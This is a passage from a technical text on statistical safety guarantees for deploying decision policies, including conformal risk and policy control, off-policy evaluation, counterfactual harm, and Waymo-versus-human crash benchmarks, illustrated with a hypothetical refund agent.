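The shop learns about single decisions from random trials. Before it uses a new policy for every request, it also wants a limit on that policy's average loss. Several methods calculate this limit from data collected under an earlier policy. They assume that past and future requests are drawn from a probability distribution, an assumption the sequence-wise guarantee doesn't make.

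### Choosing a setting from stored cases

The batch version of the method by Lekeufack and colleagues, which picks λ once from stored cases, relies on a general technique called conformal risk control. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss that setting λ would have caused on stored case $i$. With $n$ stored cases, the method picks the boldest λ for which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)\;\le\;\varepsilon-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{n}.$$

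Rearranging gives $\sum_i L_i(\lambda)+1\le\varepsilon(n+1)$. In effect, the method adds an imaginary case with the worst possible loss and requires the average loss, including that case, to be at most $\varepsilon$. With 1,999 stored requests and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it allows at most 99 mistakes.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most ε, under two conditions. The stored cases and the next one must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, and a bolder setting must never reduce the loss. The proof is short:

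1. Someone who also knew the next case could pick the boldest setting $\lambda^*$ at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most ε.
2. Because every order is equally likely, the next case could be any of the $n+1$ with equal probability. Its expected loss at $\lambda^*$ is therefore at most ε.
3. The method doesn't know the next loss and puts 1 in its place, so it never picks a bolder setting than $\lambda^*$.
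4. A more cautious setting never increases the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen setting is also at most ε.

This limit holds on average over all the samples of stored cases the shop might have had. If its sample contains unusually easy requests, the shop will choose a setting that is too bold. With 1,999 requests, the true error rate at the chosen setting can exceed 5% for almost half of all samples, though typically by less than half a percentage point.

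As Lekeufack and colleagues point out, the batch method can be used only where $L_i(\lambda)$ can be found for every setting. Stored cases are enough if the recorded outcome does not depend on what the system did and determines the loss of every possible action. Prediction sets meet these conditions, since the true answer is all that is needed to check whether a smaller set would have contained it. A simulator can also supply the losses.

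As with the old program, the refund shop can run the agent on the requests that people handled and use the audits to work out the losses of bolder settings. To do the same for more cautious settings, it would have to pay staff to decide some of the agent's requests again, without telling them what the agent did.

The shop's loss also violates the condition that bolder settings never reduce the loss, since the agent makes fewer mistakes than people on borderline requests and more on the riskiest ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the technique to losses that can rise and fall as the setting gets bolder. The method starts at the most cautious setting, tries bolder ones in turn, and stops before the first that breaks the limit. The expected loss is then at most $\varepsilon+Ks$, where $K$ limits how fast the loss can change with λ, and $s$ is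 how much the chosen λ changes on average when one stored case is swapped for another. The shop can't apply this bound directly, because the loss on a request can jump between 0 and 1 as λ passes the agent's estimate.

They tested the extended technique on about 4,850 medical questions. A language model answered each question, and a filter removed low-confidence claims from the answers. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. A stricter filter can increase this share by removing more true claims than false ones. At 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the target, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as two older methods. This loss also jumps as the threshold passes a claim, so the result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't strictly explain it.

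### Estimating the average loss of another policy

Often the records contain only the loss of the action that the system took. Off-policy evaluation reweights these records to estimate what a different policy would have lost. Suppose that policy π gathered the data and that π′ is the new policy. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid x)}{\pi(a\mid x)}\,\ell\right],$$

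where $x$ is the facts of the case and $a$ is the action. An action that the new policy takes twice as often counts double. The propensity weighting described earlier is the special case in which the new policy always takes one particular action.

Suppose the shop assigns its 2,000 borderline requests by coin toss. The agent mishandles 50 of its 1,000, and people mishandle 70 of theirs. A new policy would give the agent 80% of such requests. The weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the requests the agent handles and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for those people handle, so the estimate for the new policy is 1.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 108 mistakes.

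The shop also needs a margin of error. A 95% confidence interval contains the true average in 95% of repeated studies if the shop fixes the number of requests in advance. But managers who find the result unclear after 2,000 requests will collect more and look again. If they recalculate an ordinary interval after every request and continue long enough, it will almost certainly exclude the true average at some point.

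Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, solve this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $[L_t,U_t]$, one for each step, that satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\theta\in[L_t,U_t]\text{ for every }t\big)\ge 0.95,$$

where θ is the true value. The shop can look as often as it likes and switch to the new policy as soon as the intervals show that it is better, a practice that goes by the name "gated deployment". The policy that gathers the data may keep changing as it learns from earlier results. The mix of requests may drift too, and the intervals then follow the new policy's average up to the present.

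As with propensity weighting, every action the new policy might take must have had some chance of being taken when the data were collected, which rules out data from the refund controller. Rare actions are less of a problem than they were for older methods. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe a trial that gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000, so most of the weights are 5 and a few are 1,000. An interval whose width depends on the largest possible weight would be far too wide, so they make the width depend on how much the weighted outcomes vary in the data.

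The most restrictive condition for the shop is that past actions must not affect later requests or losses. Today's requests may depend on last week's requests, but not on how the agent handled them. Without this condition, the intervals still cover a well-defined quantity, but that quantity, like the one-step average, describes the new policy's choices on a history that the old policy created.

### An interval for a single outcome

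An average can look good while some cases go badly. Suppose a case costs $20 on average under a new policy, and the shop has enough data to place that average between $19 and $21. A single case might still cost anything from nothing to $150. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the confidence interval, which gives a range for the mean, from the prediction interval, which should contain the outcome of a single case.

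To contain 90% of outcomes, conformal prediction usually makes the interval wide enough for about 90% of the forecasting errors in stored cases. If a new policy will be making the decisions, those errors may no longer be representative. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, therefore weight each stored case by how much more likely its outcome $y$ would have been under the new policy:

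$$w(x,y)=\frac{P_{\pi'}(y\mid x)}{P_{\pi}(y\mid x)}.$$

With exact weights, the interval contains the next outcome with at least the chosen probability. If the company has to estimate the weights, coverage can fall by up to half their average error. For example, if the weights are off by 0.1 on average, the coverage of a 90% interval could fall to 85%.

In a simulation with four actions and a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90% of outcomes when the two policies were the same, 87% when they differed somewhat and 85% when they differed more. The weighted intervals stayed at 90% or 91% and became only about a tenth wider. On a dataset of website recommendations, the ordinary method's coverage instead rose from 91% to 96% as the policies differed more, so its sets of likely outcomes were larger than necessary.

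These weights require a model of how outcomes depend on actions. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random action for each stored case and keeping the case only if the recorded action matches. Suppose the old policy sent 80% of certain requests to the agent and the rest to staff, and the new one would send half to each. Drawing the agent with probability 0.2 and staff with probability 0.8 makes the two kinds of match equally common (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), so the kept cases are split evenly, as they would be under the new policy. Drawing from the new policy itself would keep half of each group, and 80% of the kept cases would still be the agent's. A second weighting then corrects for some kinds of request matching more often than others.

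Both methods guarantee coverage on average over the datasets that the company might have collected. Its actual dataset could be an unlucky one that leads to intervals that are too narrow. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, let the company choose how sure it wants to be that this hasn't happened. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Their method has two main steps:

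1. It keeps each stored case with probability $w/B$, where $w$ is now the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's, and $B$ is the largest value this ratio can take. The kept cases are distributed as if the new policy had produced them.
2. It widens the intervals until they miss few enough of the kept cases. Suppose the company wants to be 90% sure of covering at least 80% of future outcomes, and sets aside 100 kept cases for this step. The intervals may then miss at most 14 of them, although 20 misses would match the target exactly.

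Wan and colleagues compared this method with the one by Taufiq and colleagues on 2,000 simulated cases with an 80% target. The older method generally fell short of the target because its model of the outcomes had the wrong form. The new one reached the target in most runs, and requiring 99% confidence made its intervals only moderately longer. Its main drawback is that the first step discards all but about one case in $B$.

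### Why long runs are hard

All of these methods treat each request as a separate case. To estimate a whole-run counterfactual by reweighting, the shop would have to treat the entire run as one case, with a weight that is the product of the ratios at every step:

$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi'(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is everything the system has observed before it acts at step $t$. If the ratio is 2 at each of 20 steps, the weight is $2^{20}$, or about one million. This happens if the old policy tossed a coin for each request and the new one always uses the agent. Only about one recorded run in a million would have sent all 20 requests to the agent, and that run would have to stand in for a million. Every other run would have a weight of zero.

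A smaller change of policy causes the same problem over longer runs. Suppose the new policy picks the agent with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and their average square under the old policy is 1.04. By a common rule of thumb, dividing the number of recorded runs by $1.04^T$ gives the number of runs from the new policy that would be equally informative. The divisor is 2.2 for runs of 20 steps, about 50 for 100 steps and about $10^{17}$ for 1,000 steps, and the refund shop has only one run, of 10,000 steps.

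As Wan and colleagues note, one can instead learn a model of the environment, which gives steadier estimates but introduces bias if the model is wrong. The problem is also smaller if the effects of actions wear off quickly, which is the assumption that made low policy regret achievable. If each loss depends only on the current action and the four before it, each weight is a product of five ratios. If no ratio exceeds 2, the weight is at most 32, which is manageable with enough data.

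### Capping the departure from a safe policy

Even when each policy's risk estimate is right on average, the lowest of many estimates tends to be too low, because picking it favors policies that were lucky in testing. Suppose a company tests 100 policies, each on a separate set of 1,000 cases, and all of them have a true risk of 6%. The lowest estimate will be about 4.1%, so that policy will appear to satisfy a 5% limit.

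Prinster and colleagues avoid this bias by building the choice into the calibration. Their method starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose true risk is already within the tolerance, and a new policy $\pi_1$ that someone has optimized for performance. It blends the two with a cap β on the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_1(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

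The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large β gives the new policy.

To choose β, the company runs the safe policy and records its losses. For each β, from small to large, it weights every recorded case by $\pi_\beta/\pi_0$ and adds an imaginary case with the worst possible loss and the largest weight any case could have. It chooses the last β before the weighted average loss first exceeds the tolerance.

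Suppose the shop's safe policy gives the agent a random 10% of one kind of request, and the new policy would give it 80%. In 1,000 recorded requests, the agent mishandled 10 of its 100 and people mishandled 18 of their 900.

| Cap β | Agent's share of requests | Weighted average loss, including the imaginary case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 33% | 4.98% |
| 2 | 50% | 6.5% |
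| 8 | 80% | 9.1% |

With a tolerance of 5%, the search stops at a β of about 1. The agent's share can rise from 10% to about a third, but not to 80%.

At deployment, the system uses rejection sampling. It draws actions from the new policy, accepting each with probability $\min(1,\beta\pi_0/\pi_1)$, until it accepts one. At β = 1, it accepts every proposal to use a person and one in eight proposals to use the agent, which gives the agent a third of the requests. With only two actions, the shop could calculate these shares directly. Rejection sampling is more useful for a language model, because rescaling the probabilities would require summing them over every possible reply. When β is small, drawing from the safe policy and rejecting some of its proposals can be more efficient.

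For losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss under the chosen blend is at most

$$\varepsilon+\max(\varepsilon,1-\varepsilon)\,s,$$

where $s$ is now the average relative change in the chosen β when a different case replaces one recorded case. If $s$ is 1% and the tolerance is 0.05, the limit is 0.0595. The proof uses the fact that changing β by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most 1%. The cap ensures this, so the company doesn't have to assume that the losses themselves change smoothly.

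The guarantee also requires that the safe policy really is safe, that the policies all give some probability to the same actions, that the company can calculate those probabilities, and that the mix of cases stays the same. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is an average over cases and calibration data, so it doesn't show that a particular action is safe in a particular case. The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of updating, calculating these would require a sum over every possible order of the data, so the method used in practice approximates them by treating all past policies as a single mixture.

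### Experiments with the cap

The first test of policy control involved a learner that chooses which records to study next. The test was designed so that unusual records were likely to violate a constraint, and the learner preferred those records because it was uncertain about them. On datasets about robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending, the method kept violations at the 20% tolerance while the learner's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without control.

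In a second test, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial task that resembles protein design. Some sequences were infeasible, just as some proteins are impossible to produce in a laboratory. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%, while the method kept it near the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, the method also found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

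A third test searched for the highest point of a mathematical function, with a 40% tolerance for trying forbidden points. The method stayed well below 40% in all three versions of the search and did at least about as well as a standard search method, which tried forbidden points much more often. The standard method has a setting that affects how often it tries them, but it provides no way to convert a 40% tolerance into a value for that setting.

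These results suggest that the benefits of caution can sometimes offset its drawbacks when failed attempts are wasteful. They are weaker evidence for a shop that tolerates 5% mistakes, because the tolerances in these tests were between four and more than ten times as high. The tests also used fixed rules as constraints, so nobody could learn to exploit the new policy.

### Comparison with the sequence-wise guarantee

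The refund controller's bound also holds before deployment, but only for the controller, and it is weak at first. After 100 requests it allows an average loss of 0.05 + 56/100 = 0.61, because the controller learns from mistakes that have already happened. Conformal Policy Control limits the expected loss starting with the first request, and it can do so for a policy that nobody has run yet. However, its guarantee covers only the expected value, while the controller's bound holds on every run that satisfies the bound's premise.

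The main weakness of the methods in this section is that they assume the world will stay the same when the policy changes. In the fraud world, suppose the gang stays away during the random trials of the old program described earlier. As the data accumulate, a confidence sequence for the program's error rate narrows around 1%, so the shop switches to the program. The gang then arrives, and the error rate rises to 30%. More data from the trial would only have made the shop more confident that the error rate would stay near 1%.

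Conformal Policy Control would have the same problem if the agent were the safe policy and the program were the new one. Prinster and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the mix of cases and recalibrating when they occur, but by then the shop has already paid some of the forged claims.

The shop can limit this damage by keeping a controller in place after the switch. Suppose the program handles requests while λ is above 0, and staff who meet the earlier premise handle the rest. With the same starting value and step size as before, the sequence-wise bound still applies, and the shop mishandles at most 556 of the 10,000 requests instead of 3,000.

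## Comparing the system with no system

With the controller, the shop mishandles at most 556 of 10,000 requests, even if the gang attacks. To decide whether the agent is worth having, managers also need to know how many requests the shop would mishandle without the agent, which depends on what would replace it.

### Choosing the baseline

Instead of using the agent in the run with 500 mistakes, the shop could have had staff decide every request, with or without a second person checking their decisions. It could also have kept the old program or left every request unanswered. Suppose unchecked staff get 4.8% of requests wrong, as in the first example, and the shop owed a refund in 9,000 of the 10,000 cases.

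| What happens without the agent | Mistakes | Effect of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decide and a second person checks | At most 200 | At least 300 more |
| Staff decide without a check | 480 | 20 more |
| Old program decides, quiet world | 100 | 400 more |
| Old program decides, fraud world | 3,000 | 2,500 fewer |
| Nobody answers | 9,000 | 8,500 fewer |

The agent's performance is the same in every row. A seller could compare the agent with unanswered requests, a critic could compare it with staff whose work is checked, and both would report correct numbers.

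Which row matters depends on the decision, so data can't settle it. If the managers are thinking of switching the agent off, the baseline is whatever would happen next. If they had dismissed most of their staff when they deployed it, that might be several months of unanswered requests. If a customer accuses the shop of negligence, a better baseline is what a competent shop would have done. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make a similar point about medicine. To measure harm, one would compare a drug with a placebo, but a negligent decision with standard clinical practice.

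### Average effects and harm to individuals

Once the company has chosen a baseline, it can ask about the system's effect on average or on particular customers. In the original run at λ = 0.04, the agent settled 6,000 requests and got 120 wrong. Staff would have got 180 of the same requests wrong. Staff handled the other 4,000 with or without the agent, so on the recorded requests the system made 60 fewer mistakes than staff alone would have.

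These totals don't show whether the agent and the staff would have failed the same customers. The table gives the two extremes.

| | All the agent's mistakes are ones staff would also have made | None of them are |
|---|---|---|
| Customers the agent harmed | 0 | 120 |
| Customers the agent helped | 60 | 180 |
| Reduction in mistakes | 60 | 60 |

In the right-hand column, the agent lowered the average loss and still failed 120 customers whom a person would have treated correctly.

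Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, but half of those who die after treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have survived untreated.

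A trial that recorded only who survived could not tell these treatments apart, however many patients it enrolled. It would find a death rate of 20% with either treatment and 50% without, and nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Let $p_1$ be the failure rate with the system and $p_0$ the failure rate under the baseline. The share of cases that the system harms must then satisfy

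$$\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)\;\le\;\text{harm}\;\le\;\min(p_1,\;1-p_0).$$

For the treatments, this gives a range from 0 to 20%, which includes both true values, 0 and 10%.

### Defining counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues start from an outcome that the system produced and compare it with what the same person would have experienced under a default action. In terms of losses, the harm in case $t$ is

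$$h_t=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;\ell_t-\ell_t^{\text{base}})\big],$$

where $\ell_t$ is the realized loss and $\ell_t^{\text{base}}$ is the loss the same case would have had under the baseline. The expected value allows for uncertainty about the baseline's loss, given everything that did happen. The benefit is the same expression with the two losses swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected improvement over the baseline equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. For treatment 1 this is 30% − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 40% − 10%.

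In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) start instead from a decision that a person made without the system, and ask whether the same person would have done worse with it. A case can count as harmed only if the person succeeded without the system.

Measuring harm from data under the definition of Richens and colleagues requires deploying the system first, which may cause the very harm being measured. The definition of Straitouri and colleagues needs only decisions that people made on their own. Averaged over the same cases, both definitions count successes without the system that become failures with it, but they differ in which of these two outcomes has been observed. Richens and colleagues can also calculate expected harm before deployment, but only with a full causal model of how actions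 lead to outcomes.

Not everyone accepts a definition of this kind. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) also uses a default level of well-being, and an outcome can count as harmful only if it falls below that level.

### What the realized bound implies about harm

Under the definition of Richens and colleagues, the realized bound also limits harm. The baseline's loss is never negative, so $\max(0,\ell_t-\ell_t^{\text{base}})$ can't exceed $\ell_t$. Averaging over the run gives

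$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t\;\le\;\hat R_T\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac{C}{T},$$

where $C$ is the constant from the theorem. A customer whose request went well can't have been harmed, so the agent harmed at most 556 customers in 10,000, whichever baseline the company chooses.

This statement is stronger than the earlier cap on added average harm, although the number is the same, because here benefits can't offset harms. A difference in averages can be small because many harms and benefits cancel out.

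For the recorded requests, the company can sometimes set a lower limit on how many customers the agent harmed. If the baseline is staff deciding alone, the agent can't have harmed anyone whose request went to staff anyway. In the run at λ = 0.04, excluding those customers reduces the limit from 420 to 120.

The argument requires the loss to count the same damage under both policies. Suppose some customers give up when they find they are dealing with a machine, and never finish their claims. A person would have paid them, so the agent leaves them worse off, but the shop records no mistake and the bound doesn't cover their loss. The bound also doesn't cover the harm done if an agent decides every refund correctly but reveals a customer's address to a stranger, because the loss counts only wrong decisions.

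The damage must also fall within the same period. If the agent teaches customers this year that doctored photographs work, the mistakes may come next year, after the run has ended. When losses can be fractions, the bound limits the total harm but not the number of people harmed. An average loss of 0.05 could come from one customer in 20 losing everything or from every customer losing 5%.

### Losses with different causes

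The controller reacts to a mistake the same way whether or not a person would also have made it. Richens and colleagues show what can go wrong with objectives that ignore this difference. In one example, Alice invests $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. The return is expected to be $100 but varies widely. The assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that is certain to add $10.

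An assistant that penalizes variable returns never makes the trade. If the penalty is large enough, it shrinks or cancels the investment, which costs Alice money whenever the investment would have done well. This assistant treats every market loss as if it had caused the loss. An assistant that penalizes harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces Alice's expected return.

Richens and colleagues prove that, for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, actions and outcomes, some change in the world would make the best policy needlessly harmful, even if the system were retrained after the change. Another action would be at least as good for the user on average and cause less harm. The result requires that the user's preferences depend partly on outcomes and that there are at least two alternatives to the default.

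They also applied their definition to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomized trials. Lowering the dose somewhat from the one with the largest average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. The harm figure depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have fared with no drug, which the trials can't confirm.

### Experts who choose from a short list

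Straitouri and colleagues study a system that helps experts classify images. A classifier scores every possible label, and the system shows the expert a set of likely labels from which the expert must choose. The set always contains the top-scoring label, plus any other label that scores at least 1 − λ. At λ = 1 the set contains every label, so the expert in effect works alone. At λ = 0 it contains only the top-scoring label, so the classifier decides. A larger λ means more caution in this system.

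Short lists help experts avoid mistakes, but they also cause harm whenever they leave out an answer the expert would have found. To estimate how often this happens from unaided decisions alone, Straitouri and colleagues need an assumption about how people choose from shorter lists. They consider two:

- Counterfactual monotonicity: if an expert would find the right label in a longer list, the same expert would also find it in any shorter list that still contains it.
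- Interventional monotonicity: for any given image, experts are at least as likely to find the right label in the shorter list.

Under counterfactual monotonicity, harm has an exact formula. An expert who was right alone stays right if the list keeps the correct label, and must be wrong if the list omits it. So the average harm is

$$S(\lambda)=\text{share of cases where the expert was right alone and the list omits the right label}.$$

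Interventional monotonicity is weaker and gives only a range. Some experts might now fail with a short list that contains the right label, even though they succeeded alone. But for each image, experts fail with such a list no more often than they do alone. If $W(\lambda)$ is the share of cases where the expert was wrong alone and the list contains the right label, then

$$S(\lambda)\;\le\;\text{average harm}\;\le\;S(\lambda)+W(\lambda).$$

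For example, suppose experts working alone label 770 of 1,000 images correctly. Suppose also that the list omits the correct label for 20 of those 770 images and includes it for 210 of the 230 they got wrong. The exact formula gives a harm of 2%, while the weaker assumption only places it between 2% and 23%.

Only interventional monotonicity can be tested, because it compares success rates, which researchers can measure by giving different lists to different people. Counterfactual monotonicity concerns what the same person would have done with another list at the same moment, which nobody can observe. Straitouri and colleagues tested interventional monotonicity, the weaker assumption, on 194,407 decisions by 2,751 people. They had too few decisions to test each image separately, so they grouped images with the same label and similar difficulty. When the lists contained the right label, people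 did better with shorter ones, as long as the task was not too easy.

The method uses conformal risk control, the technique behind the batch version of the refund method, to keep harm below a chosen limit. The stored cases now include what the expert decided alone. Under counterfactual monotonicity, raising λ never increases harm, so the method finds the smallest safe λ and accepts every larger value. Under the weaker assumption, one part of the upper bound falls with λ and the other rises, so the method divides the harm limit between the two parts and controls each separately. Both guarantees hold on average over the stored data and assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the stored ones.

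### Accuracy and harm in the image data

The main experiment used 32,431 decisions by 145 people about noisy photographs in 16 categories, such as bears, boats and clocks. The researchers tested five classifiers, each on 50 random splits of the data. On the noisiest images they used, people working alone were right 77.1% of the time, and the best classifier was right 84.6% of the time.

If that classifier replaced the people, accuracy would rise by 7.5 percentage points. By the same reasoning as for the realized bound, up to 15.4% of cases could be harmed, because the classifier is wrong that often.

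Every setting with λ below 1 caused some harm. A harm limit of 1% ruled out the most accurate settings, although their harm was close to 1%. On the noisiest images, the trade-off between accuracy and harm was similar for all five classifiers. On clearer images, where people alone were right 86% or 90% of the time, there was hardly any trade-off.

These harm figures rely on the assumption that can't be tested. Under the weaker, testable assumption, the upper bound on harm for the best classifier was about 23% at every setting. Even at λ = 1, where the list contains every label, so the system does nothing and the true harm is zero, the upper bound equals the experts' own error rate of 22.9%. A company that accepted only the testable assumption would therefore learn little about harm from this bound. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the bounds is often large, and that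 they used a single set of images and treated all errors as equally harmful.

The refund shop can run the agent on audited requests that staff decided, as described earlier, and count those that staff got right and the agent gets wrong. This requires no assumption about how people choose, but it is still a one-step comparison.

### Staying close to an unobserved baseline

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) build the baseline into a system that learns while in use. Their main example is a trial to find a better way to lower blood pressure. Each new treatment should do almost as well as the standard one would have done for the same patient, but nobody observes the standard treatment's outcome for that patient.

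The method builds on safe Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to predict how good and how safe each untested option is. It tries options one at a time, and only those predicted to be safe. Let $Y_t$ be the outcome under the new treatment, where higher is better. The aim is to keep $Y_t$ no more than a tolerance ω below the standard treatment's outcome in all but a chosen share α of cases.

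The method works as follows:

1. It trains a predictor on stored data about the standard treatment and measures its errors on further stored cases.
2. For each patient, it adds a margin to the prediction to get an upper limit $\hat U_t$. The standard treatment's outcome exceeds this limit with probability at most δ.
3. It records a violation if $Y_t<\hat U_t-\omega$.
4. If there have been too many violations, it becomes more cautious about which options count as safe. This uses the same kind of update as the refund controller.

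Suppose the predictor expects the standard drug to lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and the margin is 4 points. If the trial tolerates a shortfall of 3 points, the new treatment must lower it by at least 11 points to avoid a recorded violation.

The update keeps recorded violations below a target α′. Some true violations go unrecorded because the standard drug would have done better than $\hat U_t$, so Avery and colleagues set the target slightly below α:

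$$\alpha'=\frac{\alpha-\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the target is about 0.04. The formula assumes that the two kinds of error are independent. Without that assumption, adding the two rates gives a limit of 5.04% instead of 5%.

This guarantee covers harm to particular patients, not just averages. The method doesn't require information about how a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related, because it compares the new outcome with a high estimate of the standard one. The drawback of this comparison is that the method records many violations that never occurred.

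The method's main assumption is that the stored cases represent the new ones, possibly after weighting. If the data came from another policy, the method reweights the cases as in off-policy evaluation. If the new patients are older than those in the data, it gives more weight to the older patients in the data. When the mix of patients drifts, it uses the standard treatment at every second step to keep the data up to date.

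Avery and colleagues tested the method on a chemical reaction simulator, where the baseline's true outcome is available, and on a public dataset of movie ratings. In the movie test, the system tried to recommend less popular movies while keeping users' ratings from falling too far below their ratings for one of the five most popular movies. They chose users who had already rated all of the relevant movies, so the baseline's outcome was known.

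Recorded violations stayed below the 10% limit in both tests, and only a few of them were real. An ordinary search without a safety constraint far exceeded the limit. Allowing a larger shortfall let the method return to the baseline less often and find better options. Noisy data or a poor predictor made it return to the baseline more often, but violations stayed within the limit. The guarantee failed when the weights were wrong.

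For the refund shop, that failure matters most. If the baseline is the old program, the stored data contain no forged claims from the gang, and weighting the data differently cannot add them.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, regularly compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles.

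| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The human benchmark comes from police reports and estimates of how far people drive. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, published the method at an earlier stage, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. It adjusts the human data in several ways:

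- It uses only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo served in the same counties, which excludes freeways.
- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. This matters because the benchmark for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.
- It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. A typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.
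- It raises the human rate of injury crashes, because about 32% of them never reach the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.

The correction for unreported crashes is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using crash reports that federal rules require from operators of driverless cars. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes, so the researchers judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes reported by Waymo and other companies met that standard.

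According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

Smart Cities Dive reports overall rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Even if the researchers had judged twice as many of Waymo's crashes serious enough to report, its rate would still have been 37% lower than the human drivers' rate.

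### What the benchmark can't rule out

Waymo chose the "status quo" as its baseline, meaning everyone who currently drives in those areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The company considered comparing its cars with sober, attentive drivers or with human taxi drivers, but found no suitable public data on how far these groups drive. A comparison of insurance claims did use a stricter baseline, people driving recent car models. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than this group, and 92% fewer than human drivers overall.

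Some differences in driving conditions remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so the benchmark can't be adjusted for time of day. Underreporting may also vary between cities. And Waymo has not driven enough miles for deaths to be compared separately from serious injuries.

The benchmark also assumes that a person would have driven the same miles, but some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a train or stayed at home. On the published rates, the service still reduces injury crashes if at least 18% of its miles replace ordinary driving (0.67/3.77 = 0.18). The comparison also would not count a crash in which a Waymo stopped suddenly and two other cars collided without touching it. Police data omit human drivers in the same position, but Waymos and human drivers might cause such crashes at different rates.

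These gaps could change the size of the effect, but it is hard to see how they could account for a difference of 82%.

The figures are less informative about particular crashes. Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, while the benchmark implies about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. Human drivers might have avoided some or all of the 180. If the benchmark is right, the cars therefore caused between 0 and 180 injury crashes that would not otherwise have happened, and prevented between 840 and 1,020.

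### What a randomized holdout would show

In a randomized holdout, the operator withholds the system from a random share of cases and compares the results. A taxi company could send a human driver to one request in twenty, chosen at random. The two groups of trips would then be alike on average in time of day, weather, route and passengers. If every car carried the same sensors, reporting would be alike too.

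The lottery would also change the baseline for the driverless cars from everyone on the road to the drivers the company hires, who may be safer than average. That baseline is more relevant to a company deciding whether to send a driverless car or a human driver.

A holdout has to be large when failures are rare. At the benchmark rates, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes in 5 million miles, compared with three or four for Waymo's cars. That is enough to detect a difference in injury crashes, but the human drivers would have only about one serious crash. The trial would also cause about 15 injury crashes that the driverless cars would have avoided, so it is hard to justify given the existing evidence.

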